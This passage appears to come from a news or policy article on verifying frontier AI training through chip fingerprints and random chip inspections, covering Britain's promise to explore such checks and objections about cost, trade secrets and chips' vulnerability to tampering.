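A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of undeclared work. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a developer secretly used a share *f* of its chips and inspectors examined *k* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one secretly used chip would be about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If *f* were 1 per cent and *k* were 300, the chance would be about 95 per cent, even if the developer owned many thousands of chips.

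Fingerprints could also help AISI with its existing work. If AISI recorded a fingerprint of the model it tested, a trusted chip could later confirm that customers were using the same model. This check would not cover filters and other safeguards outside the model, which developers often change separately.

### What Britain has promised, and the objections

Narayan promised to explore verification but announced no budget or specific project for it. The Cabinet Office added only that it would give details of its support "in the coming months".

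Britain has relevant skills. Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones, is based in Cambridge, and the University of Cambridge helped develop CHERI, a way of building stronger security into processors. But American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, and a Taiwanese company makes most of them. Britain can invent and demonstrate a good check, but those companies or their governments would have to adopt it.

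One objection is cost. Secure logging takes up space on a chip, inspectors must be paid, and the chips already in data centres were not built for this. Supporters reply that only the largest data centres need checking, that random sampling limits the work, and that operators replace their chips every few years. The cost seems manageable if designers start early, but much higher if a government wants the system next year.

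Developers also have good reason to fear for their secrets, because a training record contains some of a company's most valuable information and a foreign inspector could be a spy. Fingerprints partly solve this problem because they reveal so little. Protecting secrets is harder when inspectors repeat the training, since someone has to handle the real data and model, but they could do it on sealed computers inside the developer's building and take away only the result.

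The strongest objection is that the technology is not ready. A check on a chip's owner has to work even though the owner has physical access to the chip, and unlimited time and good engineers to tamper with it. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors whose security features were meant to prove what a computer is running. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are another concern, because chips would need digital signatures to prove that their fingerprints were genuine. Chips also cannot report on a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

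Supporters want to combine several methods, because seals that show tampering, surprise visits, electricity records and chip sales figures can each catch some of what the others miss. Nuclear inspectors similarly combine cameras, seals and records of nuclear material. The argument is fair, but the nuclear system took decades to build and still depends on states letting inspectors in. A voluntary trial at a British data centre, with engineers paid to defeat the checks, would show how well they work before Britain asks the G20 to rely on them.
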